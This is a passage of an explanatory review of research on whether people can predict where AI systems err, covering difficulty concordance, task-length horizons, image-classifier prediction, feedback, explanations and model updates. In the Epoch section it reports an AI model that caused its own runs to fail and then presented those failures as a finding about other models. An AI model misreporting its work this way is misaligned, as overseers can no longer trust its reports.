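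The participants also expected the AI to choose as they had chosen themselves. In the same problem, a participant who gave ten tokens more than average typically predicted that the AI would give about five more. Generous participants also predicted more generous choices in a problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just remembering their earlier answers. Another 300 people, who were asked to predict other people's choices, projected their own choices only slightly more than the first group had projected theirs onto the AI. Participants with more experience of AI projected just as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate.

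These problems have no right answers, so the experiment does not measure how well people predict an AI's errors. But it suggests that overseers may rely on their own experience as well as their idea of the average person. Two overseers could then make opposite predictions about the same system because one finds statistics hard and the other finds it easy. He et al. think that newer models may come closer to what the average person expects, but that people will keep projecting their individual preferences.

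### When projection is a sensible default

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human projection is a mistake. It gives someone who knows little about an AI a starting point, and learning about each kind of task separately takes much longer. Whether projection helps depends on how closely the AI's errors follow human difficulty. That relationship varied even among the models of 2023. When the researchers gave the same mathematics questions to Google's Bard, its success rate fell by about 0.3 points for each point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that participants expected of ChatGPT.

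An overseer with 100 such questions might have time to check ten answers. Bard got about 35% of the questions wrong overall, but about half of the hardest tenth, so checking its answers to the ten hardest questions would find about five errors, compared with three or four in a random ten. Checking ChatGPT 3.5's answers to the ten hardest would find about two errors, much the same as checking at random. GPT-4 answered roughly 95% of the questions correctly, so either method would find few errors.

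Projection is more misleading when an overseer uses it to judge a whole system from one or two results. A mistake on an easy question can make a useful AI look incompetent, and a success on a hard one can make an unreliable AI look safe to use on everything easier. An overseer can detect the problem with a modest record of scored answers. In the delegation game, an overseer who projects fully would expect the AI to solve 90% of the easy questions and 42% of the hard ones. With 30 results of each type, the gap between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about 12 points, so the overseer could easily tell a 48-point gap from no gap.

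## Whether AI fails where people expect it to

How hard people find a school mathematics problem was a fair guide to whether Bard would get it wrong, but nearly useless for predicting ChatGPT 3.5's mistakes. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is a much broader study, covering 32 language models and five kinds of task. It includes ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The models came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation. The researchers tested whether models make their errors on the items that people find hard, a match they call difficulty concordance.

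### One scale for five kinds of task

The researchers gave the models about 9,300 items, including sums, anagrams and chemistry questions, and needed to compare their difficulty on one scale. For each task except science, they looked for a simple feature that makes items harder for people. In a survey (S1), participants recruited through Prolific, mostly non-experts, attempted items and judged how hard they were. The researchers kept the feature that best matched these judgments and converted it into a score from 0 to 100, meant to represent the percentage of people expected to fail the item.

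| Task | Sign of difficulty | Easier example (score) | Harder example (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | An 11-digit number plus a 5-digit one (65) |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Geography | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | Largest city within 39 km of Akil (over 99) |
| Science | People's ratings of each question | What light can do when it shines through a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction (over 99) |
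| Text transformation | Length of the text and amount of editing | Find the domain in an email address (39) | List a patient's drugs from a medical history (65) |

The conversion is a logistic curve, like the one in the Rasch model. For addition, the published examples fit this formula:

expected failure = 1 / (1 + exp(1.22 − 0.61 × carries))

The scale uses the number of carries in a sum to estimate the percentage of people who would get it wrong. The estimate is 23% for no carries, 35% for one, 65% for three and 99% for nine, so the scale has no items that everyone is expected to solve. It is also crude because it counts only carries, which gives 3 + 7 the same score as 24427 + 7120. The numbers had anywhere from 1 to 100 digits, so a 90-digit number plus a 2-digit one could also count as easy, although most people would probably make a mistake copying the digits. Some of the models' errors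 on "easy" items may therefore be errors on items that people would not find easy.

### Right, wrong or no answer

Each model answered every item with 15 wordings of the instructions, which produced about 4.2 million answers. Software sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer can be a refusal, an excuse, or text that does not answer the question.

Avoidant answers count as failures, but an overseer can see them. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 items right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The newer model is right more often, but the overseer has to find 28 plausible errors instead of 10.

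Zhou and colleagues compared "raw" models, trained only to continue text, with models that developers had further trained to follow instructions or please human raters. The further-trained models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. In every model family, the models avoided hard questions barely more often than easy ones, even though they were more likely to get the hard ones wrong.

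This was only a limited loss, because much of the raw models' avoidance was rambling text that happened not to contain an answer, rather than caution. The further-trained models more often avoided a question with a reply such as "I don't know", which is more useful, though they did so inconsistently.

### Errors at every level of difficulty

Every model got fewer items right as the items got harder for people, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can roughly predict how well a model will do on items within a given task.

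These correlations are much higher than they would be for single answers, because the researchers sorted each task's items into 30 bins by difficulty and compared the bins. Suppose a model's success rate falls steadily from 90% on the easiest items to 50% on the hardest. With 50 items in each bin, difficulty would correlate at about −0.9 with the bins' success rates, but at only −0.25 with success on single items. An overseer who ranked the items perfectly by human difficulty would reach an AUC of 0.66.

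The models were unreliable even on easy items. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right, and GPT-4 still failed some very simple anagrams, geography questions and text transformations. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Science was also the only task in which people had rated each question, so better measures of difficulty might have revealed more areas of reliable performance in the other tasks.

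GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear progress on easy ones. The researchers suggest this is because developers keep adding harder material to the training data, and because benchmarks score models on how many items they get right, even if they miss some easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty concordance by how sharply a model's success rate drops as difficulty rises. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. If success falls along a logistic curve, the measure is the curve's steepest slope. The model that declines gently from 90% to 50% would score badly, despite the strong correlation across its bins. On this measure, the further-trained models were less concordant than the raw ones.

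Lower concordance makes a model harder to predict, but not necessarily less useful. In this invented example, a new model improves only on hard items:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items right (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Hard items right (of 100) | 20 | 70 |
| Total errors | 100 | 50 |
| AUC from human difficulty | 0.80 | 0.57 |

An overseer who predicts which answers will be right from how hard each item is for people does far worse with the new model than with the old one. But if the overseer has time to check 50 answers and picks hard items, about 60 errors remain with the old model and 35 with the new one.

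The researchers propose that developers train models for difficulty concordance, using large collections of people's expectations. A developer could meet that target by making a model worse at hard items, so they would also need to measure accuracy. Teaching a model to decline hard questions that it would get wrong is more promising, since it would not reduce the number of correct answers.

Difficulty also doesn't account for the effect of wording. In the paper's opening example, a model fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". Further training made models more consistent across the 15 wordings, but at every level of difficulty, success on some items still depended on the wording. If a model solves an item under eight wordings and fails it under seven, someone who knows only the item can't expect to predict much better than chance whether the model will get it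 right.

### When people check the answers

Unpredictable errors would matter less if people caught them afterwards. In a second survey, S2, participants marked a model's answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on wrong answers that people accepted as correct, the more dangerous kind of supervision error.

Participants often accepted wrong answers in all but a few areas. The clearest exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Anyone can see whether "quoting" uses all the letters of "ngiotuq", even if they could not have found the word themselves. Checking a geography answer is harder because it requires knowing which towns lie within the given distance and how large they are.

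People also did not become suspicious enough as the items got harder. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and reviewers accept 40% of the wrong answers in each group. They would then accept 4 wrong answers per 100 easy items and 24 per 100 hard ones. A reviewer who cannot check a hard answer, but knows that the model usually fails such items, should reject it or at least say "unsure". The participants could answer "unsure" but still accepted many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance. It may also be inexperience, since someone who has never seen the model's record has little reason to distrust a fluent answer.

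The paper calls relying on human oversight of these systems "a hazard". That seems fair for the general public, but the survey is much weaker evidence about experts who review work in their own field. A chemist, for example, would probably reject many of the chemistry answers that these participants accepted.

### Why school mathematics looked different

Zhou and colleagues found a strong relation between a task's difficulty for humans and the model's success for every GPT model, including a version of GPT-3.5 from the same year as the one Dreyfuss and Raux tested. So the choice of model probably does not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

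Part of the difference is statistical. The strong correlations in the *Nature* study are for bins of items, while Dreyfuss and Raux looked at single questions, where even a real relation looks weak. The school questions also stopped at high school level, whereas the *Nature* items went up to 100-digit sums and graduate chemistry. A narrower range of difficulty makes success harder to predict. In the earlier example of a model whose accuracy declines from 90% to 50%, an overseer who saw only the middle half of the items would reach an AUC of 0.58 instead of 0.66.

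The kind of task probably matters too. Human difficulty should predict an AI's errors best when a task is hard for people and the AI for the same reason. A long sum is harder for people because it has more steps, and each step is another chance for a language model to make a mistake. Extra letters in an anagram have the same effect. But adults can find a school mathematics question hard simply because they have forgotten what a logarithm is, and a language model does not have that problem.

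In both studies, AI got some easy items wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, failed some of the mathematics questions that almost everyone got right.

Newer systems have made some of these results obsolete. The *Nature* study excluded models that use external tools or more elaborate reasoning. A model that can run a short program adds 100-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, so the number of carries no longer predicts whether it will get a sum right.

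### Human time as a measure of difficulty

For longer tasks, researchers often measure difficulty by how long a skilled person needs. The best-known example is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They timed people on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. The leading models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on those that took more than about four hours.

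METR summarizes each model by its 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The method resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(horizon / human time)))

The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *b* is 0.6 and a model's horizon is one hour:

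| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The time a task takes a human is a good guide for choosing between a five-minute task and a two-day one, but a poor guide for choosing among tasks of about an hour. Even if the formula were exactly right, its prediction for a one-hour task would be no better than a coin toss. METR also found that models did worse than the human time suggested on "messier" tasks, which are closer to real work because, for instance, the goal is less clear or mistakes are harder to undo.

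The time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation between tasks in average success across many models (R² of about 0.83). But averaging over models removes much of the unpredictability, just as binning did in the *Nature* study, and an overseer usually has to predict a single attempt by one model. Newer models have far longer horizons, so the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict are now longer.

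### Famous problems and ordinary work

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that no one had been able to solve. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

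Few people seem to have expected AI to solve big open problems in mathematics in 2026. Early in the year, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* thought that AI would affect mathematics most by changing daily work, "not by solving big open problems". In October, OpenAI published a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". A proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

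The share of people who fail at a problem can't predict which open problems AI will solve, because it is 100% for all of them. An overseer would need a finer measure of human difficulty, such as how prominent a problem is or how long experts have worked on it. Prominence would have been a bad guide in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The results covered 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important, as ranked by AI systems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, it released results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other problems. The comparison is rough, since important problems aren't always the hardest, and OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the result on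 the Riemann hypothesis.

Many people also expected AI to mainly find counterexamples, since a computer can search many cases and a single exception disproves a general claim. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was almost the same, at 21%. Anyone relying on this expectation would have failed to predict about four in five of the AI successes.

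These lists of successes can give a false impression of the success rate. AI produced no result on about nine in ten of the problems in OpenAI's October set. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the rate under controlled conditions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. An expert may be able to pick out problems that are also hard for AI, but showing this would require the success rate on the other 584. The 652 open problems also excluded any that earlier AI systems had already solved.

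The same systems do badly at some work that people do every week. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models each met 65% of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

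In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

The mathematics and office-work results count success differently, so they don't show that famous mathematics is now easier for AI than office work. A model passes an Epoch task only if it meets every requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are ones that AI had not yet mastered.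 In mathematics, the count of 32 omits the number of failed attempts.

Even so, the contrast is hard to fit onto one scale of difficulty. In the Rasch model, an agent that could solve problems no mathematician could would almost never fail at an ordinary employee's routine work. How hard people find an item may still help an overseer rank items of the same kind, as it did in the *Nature* study, but it is a poor basis for comparing the difficulty of a proof with that of a chart.

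Some tasks that are easy for people and were once hard for AI are no longer hard for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 99.9% on it and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. An overseer who had learned to expect AI to fail at such puzzles would be wrong about this model almost every time.

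How clearly a task defines success may be a better guide to whether AI will fail at it than how hard people find it. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment or for picking up a style from examples. Results in mathematics also fit this pattern, since a proof is either valid or not, and 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof that a computer could check. However, the evidence from Epoch covers only a small number of tasks at one organisation, and performance can vary among clearly defined fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, at 164 to 167. An overseer who switches from one to the other can't assume that the new system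 will have the same strengths.

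## Whether practice, feedback and explanations improve predictions

An overseer can learn where an unfamiliar AI system fails by watching its results. Kelly and colleagues tested how well people do this in their quiz experiment, with 203 online workers in January 2023. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another agent, which was an AI for half of them and a person for the rest. Two thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores.

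The researchers matched the AI's scores to the people's on each topic, so participants had no good reason to rate the AI higher. Without feedback, they still rated it about two questions per set above another person. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they rated a strong AI about 0.6 questions above an equally strong person, and a weak AI about 0.2 above an equally weak person. Feedback removed most of the gap between their ratings of the AI and of people, but it did not make their estimates accurate. Participants still expected the weak AI and the weak person to score about as well as they did themselves, although the participants' own scores were about three questions higher.

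Participants learned less about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The weak AI answered about 30% of the questions on art and cities correctly, 52% on video games and 63% on mathematics. After the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for games and mathematics had been too low. In the last round, the estimates differed by topic but were still too close to the AI's overall average. Participants also expected an AI's abilities to be more strongly correlated with each other than a person's.

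Participants learned something about how the AI's ability varied by topic. Kelly and colleagues compared two statistical models of participants' beliefs, one with a single ability for the AI and one with a separate ability for each topic. They used both models to predict the estimates participants would give in the last round. The single-ability model gave the actual estimate a typical probability of 16%, and the model with separate abilities gave it 18%. Assigning equal probability to each of the 13 possible scores would give 8%.

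Some of the participants' caution about topics was sensible. By the last round they had seen only three scores per topic, and a score on 12 questions depends partly on luck. If luck affected each question independently, the best estimates would have kept only about three quarters of the differences that participants saw between topics. The researchers also used different language models for different topics to match the people's scores, and a single real system's abilities may well be more correlated across topics. The way a system is presented may matter too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation game, presenting the AI as a "black box" helped people judge two skills separately.

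The quiz tested how well participants predicted scores, and their only feedback was scores. They never learned which questions the AI had got wrong, so they had little chance to get better at predicting individual answers.

### Foreseeing mistakes with pictures

People seem to do better with image classifiers, which are AI systems that name what a picture shows. In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), Nartker and colleagues used ordinary photographs that many classifiers get wrong. A classifier may mistake a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom. In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted what the machines would mistake them for. Participants chose between two options in all four experiments, so guessing would have been right half the time. In the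 fifth, they could still anticipate the errors when the photographs appeared one after another, which is closer to an overseer's work.

An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested 200 people on 48 computer-generated images designed to fool a classifier. The classifier had labeled them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the classifier's label and a random label from another image, and picked the classifier's label 75% of the time, according to ScienceBlog. But a random label is often easy to rule out, and later experiments with more carefully chosen images and labels found agreement close to chance.

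The photographs in the 2023 study were extreme cases too. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of such photographs on which one standard classifier was right only about 2% of the time. It is much easier to tell photographs that nearly every machine gets wrong from those that nearly every machine gets right than to rank the ones in between.

Pictures may still be easier to judge than questions in words, because the cause of an error is often visible. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) lists common causes, including poor light, motion blur, distant or partly hidden objects, and unusual angles. An overseer can see all of these before seeing the system's answer. People can also see that the bird and its shadow look like a sundial. But a trivia question about an obscure town looks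 much like one about a famous town to someone who knows neither, and the wording doesn't show what a language model has learned about them.

This advantage disappears when machines and people find different things confusing. *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that almost every image alteration it tested made nearly every classifier worse, often catastrophically. People's expectations of the classifiers matched human errors more closely than the machines' errors, so people again seem to have projected their own difficulties onto the machines. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that a person and a machine together did significantly better than any two machines, which is what we would expect if people and machines fail on different images. The size of the mismatch is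 hard to measure, though. *Do machines fail like humans?* (2026) argues that such comparisons must allow for how hard each image is to perceive, since the same amount of blur may be severe for people and mild for a machine.

Müller's own experiments concern judgments made after the system has answered. In the first, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of images showing people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it supposedly detected. Müller made the AI miss some people who were hard to see and some who were in plain sight. Participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100. Across the three experiments, people's position relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and only had to detect people. Giving dangerous misses more weight makes sense when deciding whether a train is safe,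 but an overseer who remembers mainly those misses will get a distorted idea of which people the system tends to miss.

### Practice with feedback

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) studied people's predictions about an AI's individual answers. The AI was a 2016 model that answered questions about images, such as what colour an umbrella was. It got 62% of a standard test right, compared with 83% for people. Eighty-eight people with no experience of the model predicted whether it would succeed on 1,000 image-question pairs. They were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success (61.5%).

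The participants predicted success for 75% of the pairs. The reported figures imply that they predicted success for about 79% of the questions the model got right and 70% of those it got wrong, an AUC of only 0.54. They often expected the model to answer counting questions correctly, though models of this kind were poor at counting.

The researchers then tested whether practice with feedback improved predictions. Each participant saw one question paired with 100 different images. For the first 50 images, some participants learned after each prediction whether the model had been right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50. On those, the participants who had received feedback were right about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Always predicting success would have been right 58% of the time. The paper reports only 28 participants for this comparison, across two different tasks.

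A gain of 13 points is large, but it does not prove that participants learned which images the model would fail on. They may have learned only how good the model was at their one question. If it got 90% right on three of the study's seven questions and 35% on the other four, its average would be about 59%, close to the real figure. Participants who noticed only whether the model usually got their question right or wrong, and predicted that every time, would then be right about 76% of the time, matching the real result without distinguishing between images.

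The second task gives better evidence of learning. Participants had to guess the model's exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones, and someone who can do that can often tell whether the answer will be wrong. Feedback raised their success rate from 21% to 51%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31%, so participants must have learned how its answers depended on the image. For instance, they noticed that the model was bad at detailed counting and based its numbers on the rough layout of the scene.

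Easier practice was less useful. In one version, participants saw groups of 4 to 16 images to which the model had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. They guessed correctly more often during practice than people who saw one image at a time (69% against 49%), but less often on single images afterwards (42% against 51%). Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that looking for what the images had in common distracted people from the details of each one.

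Overseers also learn less from practice as models improve. This model failed about 42% of the time, so 50 examples contained around 21 failures. A model that is right 95% of the time would produce only two or three, with an 8% chance of none. An overseer would then need far more examples, or a collection of known failures. *Clarify* (2024) describes a study in which people looked at images that a classifier had got wrong and described what the images had in common. One participant did well with just the word "men" but sometimes had to combine features, such as dark backgrounds and many trees. Another understood the aim but found the classifier's weakness hard to identify.

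### Errors that people can learn

How much practice helps depends on the pattern of the AI's errors. According to Kelly and colleagues, experiments by Bansal and colleagues in 2019 showed that people have a weaker idea of where an AI fails when the boundary between its right and wrong answers is more complex and random.

A failure pattern is harder to find when it depends on more features. Suppose an overseer can see ten features of each image, each either present or absent. There are 20 possible rules that use one feature, such as "fails when the image is dark", and 180 that use two, such as "fails when it is dark and crowded". The overseer needs more examples to eliminate the wrong two-feature rules, and each combination also appears less often than either of its features.

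Randomness in a system's failures limits how well even a perfect learner can predict them. If a system fails on every dark image and on no others, an overseer who knows this can predict its failures with an AUC of 1. If it fails on 70% of dark images and 10% of the rest, and a fifth of all images are dark, an overseer who knows only these failure rates and which images are dark has an AUC of about 0.78.

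*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that people who understood an AI's consistent errors were better at choosing when to use it. Researchers gave AI players in a combat game hidden faults. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a fault could also work around it, for example by drawing enemies out of that quarter.

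The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is harder to understand. That is plausible when mistakes have serious consequences and the person can take over. But the faults in this game followed exact rules, and an overseer of a language model can rarely assume that the model's faults will do the same.

### Explanations

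Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested three kinds of explanation with the question-answering model and found that none significantly improved people's predictions, whether or not participants also got feedback. One was a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were heat maps of the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. Many researchers have hoped that people would predict a model better if they could see something of how it reaches its answers.

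The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. The confidence charts also contained little useful information, since a simple cutoff on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted success only 60% of the time. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

Explanations can even do harm. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed people an image and its correct label, told them that a classifier had got it wrong, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Some participants also saw heat maps. In the first experiment, the maps lowered accuracy from 81 to 73%. In the second, which kept the two groups of participants separate, accuracy fell from 73 to 63%. Results in the second experiment varied with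 the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause of the error | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 84% | 66% |
| The classifier relied on the background | 59% | 41% |
| The classifier relied on part of the object | 52% | 57% |
| The classifier named another object in the image | 71% | 74% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. People can usually see for themselves that one object looks like another, so a map may only distract them. A map could help more when the classifier has picked out one part of the image, because the map shows that part, but the gains here are too small to establish this. Participants already knew that the classifier had failed, so the experiment tested only whether they could predict its wrong answer.

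In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), explanations made people worse at identifying images themselves. Participants predicted a classifier's results and also said what each image really showed. They first named 99% of the images correctly. This fell to 92 or 93% when they could also see other images that the classifier treated as similar, while a group that never saw the similar images stayed at about 98%. An overseer who starts to interpret images in line with the classifier's output may predict its answers better but notice fewer of its errors.

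Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), however, found in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* that heat maps and example images each helped people catch a classifier's errors, though the two together helped less than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers had found earlier that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions as they do. Explanations may help people when that assumption is wrong and hinder them when it is roughly right, which would fit the harm that Shen and Huang found for objects that look alike.

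All these explanations came from image models. A language model's written reasoning is easier to follow, but it usually comes with the answer, so it can help an overseer check the work but not decide in advance what to delegate.

### Reading a track record

Feedback helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) studied how people interpret a short record of successes and failures. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight results and, after each sequence, decided whether to count on the next result being a success. The researchers told some participants that the results came from an AI predicting share prices, others that they came from a person doing the same, and the rest that they came from dice.

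Participants were more likely to count on a success when most of the eight results had been successes than when most had been failures. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the person and 30 for the dice. The gap between the AI and the person was significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison, so it is probably small. Participants expected luck to turn after recent successes with the dice, but showed little sign of this with the AI or the person.

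People therefore seem to treat an AI's record as a sign of skill, much as they treat a person's. In this experiment, that may have been a mistake, because past results were probably a better guide to the dice rolls than to the forecasts. Each sequence of dice rolls had a fixed but unknown threshold for success. If all six thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would make another success about 70% likely. The forecasters saw only five days of price movements for an unnamed share and were probably little better than chance, so six correct forecasts out of eight are much weaker evidence that the next will be correct.

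Participants then learned how many of their guesses had been right, and chose an AI or a person as the source of one last sequence. The researchers had arranged for some participants to do well and others badly. Among participants who had seen the AI's results, 65% of those set up to do well chose the AI again, compared with 47% of those set up to do badly. Among those who had seen a person's results, 75% and 88%, respectively, switched to the AI. People seem to leave a source whose results they failed to predict, whether an AI or a person. Switching is reasonable if the new source is easier to predict, but these participants had no evidence that it was.

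### When the model is updated

An update that improves a model can still make what an overseer has learned about it incorrect. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues describe a user's idea of an AI as a rule for whether to trust it on each input. The user develops this rule over many interactions with the old model and may keep applying it to the new one.

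Suppose an overseer handles 50 invoices and 50 contracts a week. The old model is good at invoices, so the overseer accepts those unchecked and corrects every error in the contracts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices right (of 50, unchecked) | 48 | 43 |
| Contracts right (of 50, all checked) | 30 | 47 |
| Total right | 78 | 90 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 7 |

The new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one, but more than three times as many get past the overseer. If the overseer noticed the change and checked the invoices instead, only three errors would get past.

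Developers can train a new model to keep getting right what the old one got right, but Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) note in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that the more compatible a model has to be with its predecessor, the more accuracy it loses. In the example, a new model that got 48 invoices and 38 contracts right would make 14 errors instead of 10, but only two would go uncaught. Martinez and colleagues improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users, by adapting the training to individual users. Such adaptation is harder for a language model that millions of people share.

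In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who had learned to predict one question-answering model could also predict another, though both models did the same task and may well have had similar weaknesses. The researchers still recommend a new round of practice after every major update.

An overseer can also keep a set of scored items and rerun them after each update. With 50 invoices and 50 contracts, the improvement on contracts from 60% to 94% would be obvious, but the fall on invoices from 96% to 86% would be easy to mistake for chance, since the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points. To catch a new weakness in the work that nobody checks, the overseer would need more test items of the kind the old model handled well.

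## Forecasts by professionals, by AI agents and by trained predictors

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers judging an unfamiliar system on short questions. Professionals who know their field and use AI on their own work ought to predict it better. The best-known test of their forecasts is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which software developers predicted how much time AI would save them.

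### Forecasts of time saved

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

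In one task, a function that splits text into sentences returned every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the repair took 24 minutes.

On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists expecting a time saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists expecting 38%. Even after the study, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct feedback to correct this belief.

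The developers were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But this doesn't show that they knew which tasks AI would help with, because each task was timed only with AI or only without it. For example, nobody can tell whether AI would have saved 15 minutes on the exclamation marks.

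The trial measured time saved, not whether the AI was right. A developer could correctly predict that AI would write a working function and still underestimate the time needed to instruct it, wait for it and check the result. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, so they may have overrated its accuracy, but the trial can't separate that mistake from misjudgments about time. In a later note, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the finding that AI slows developers down.

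The slowdown itself is now history. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

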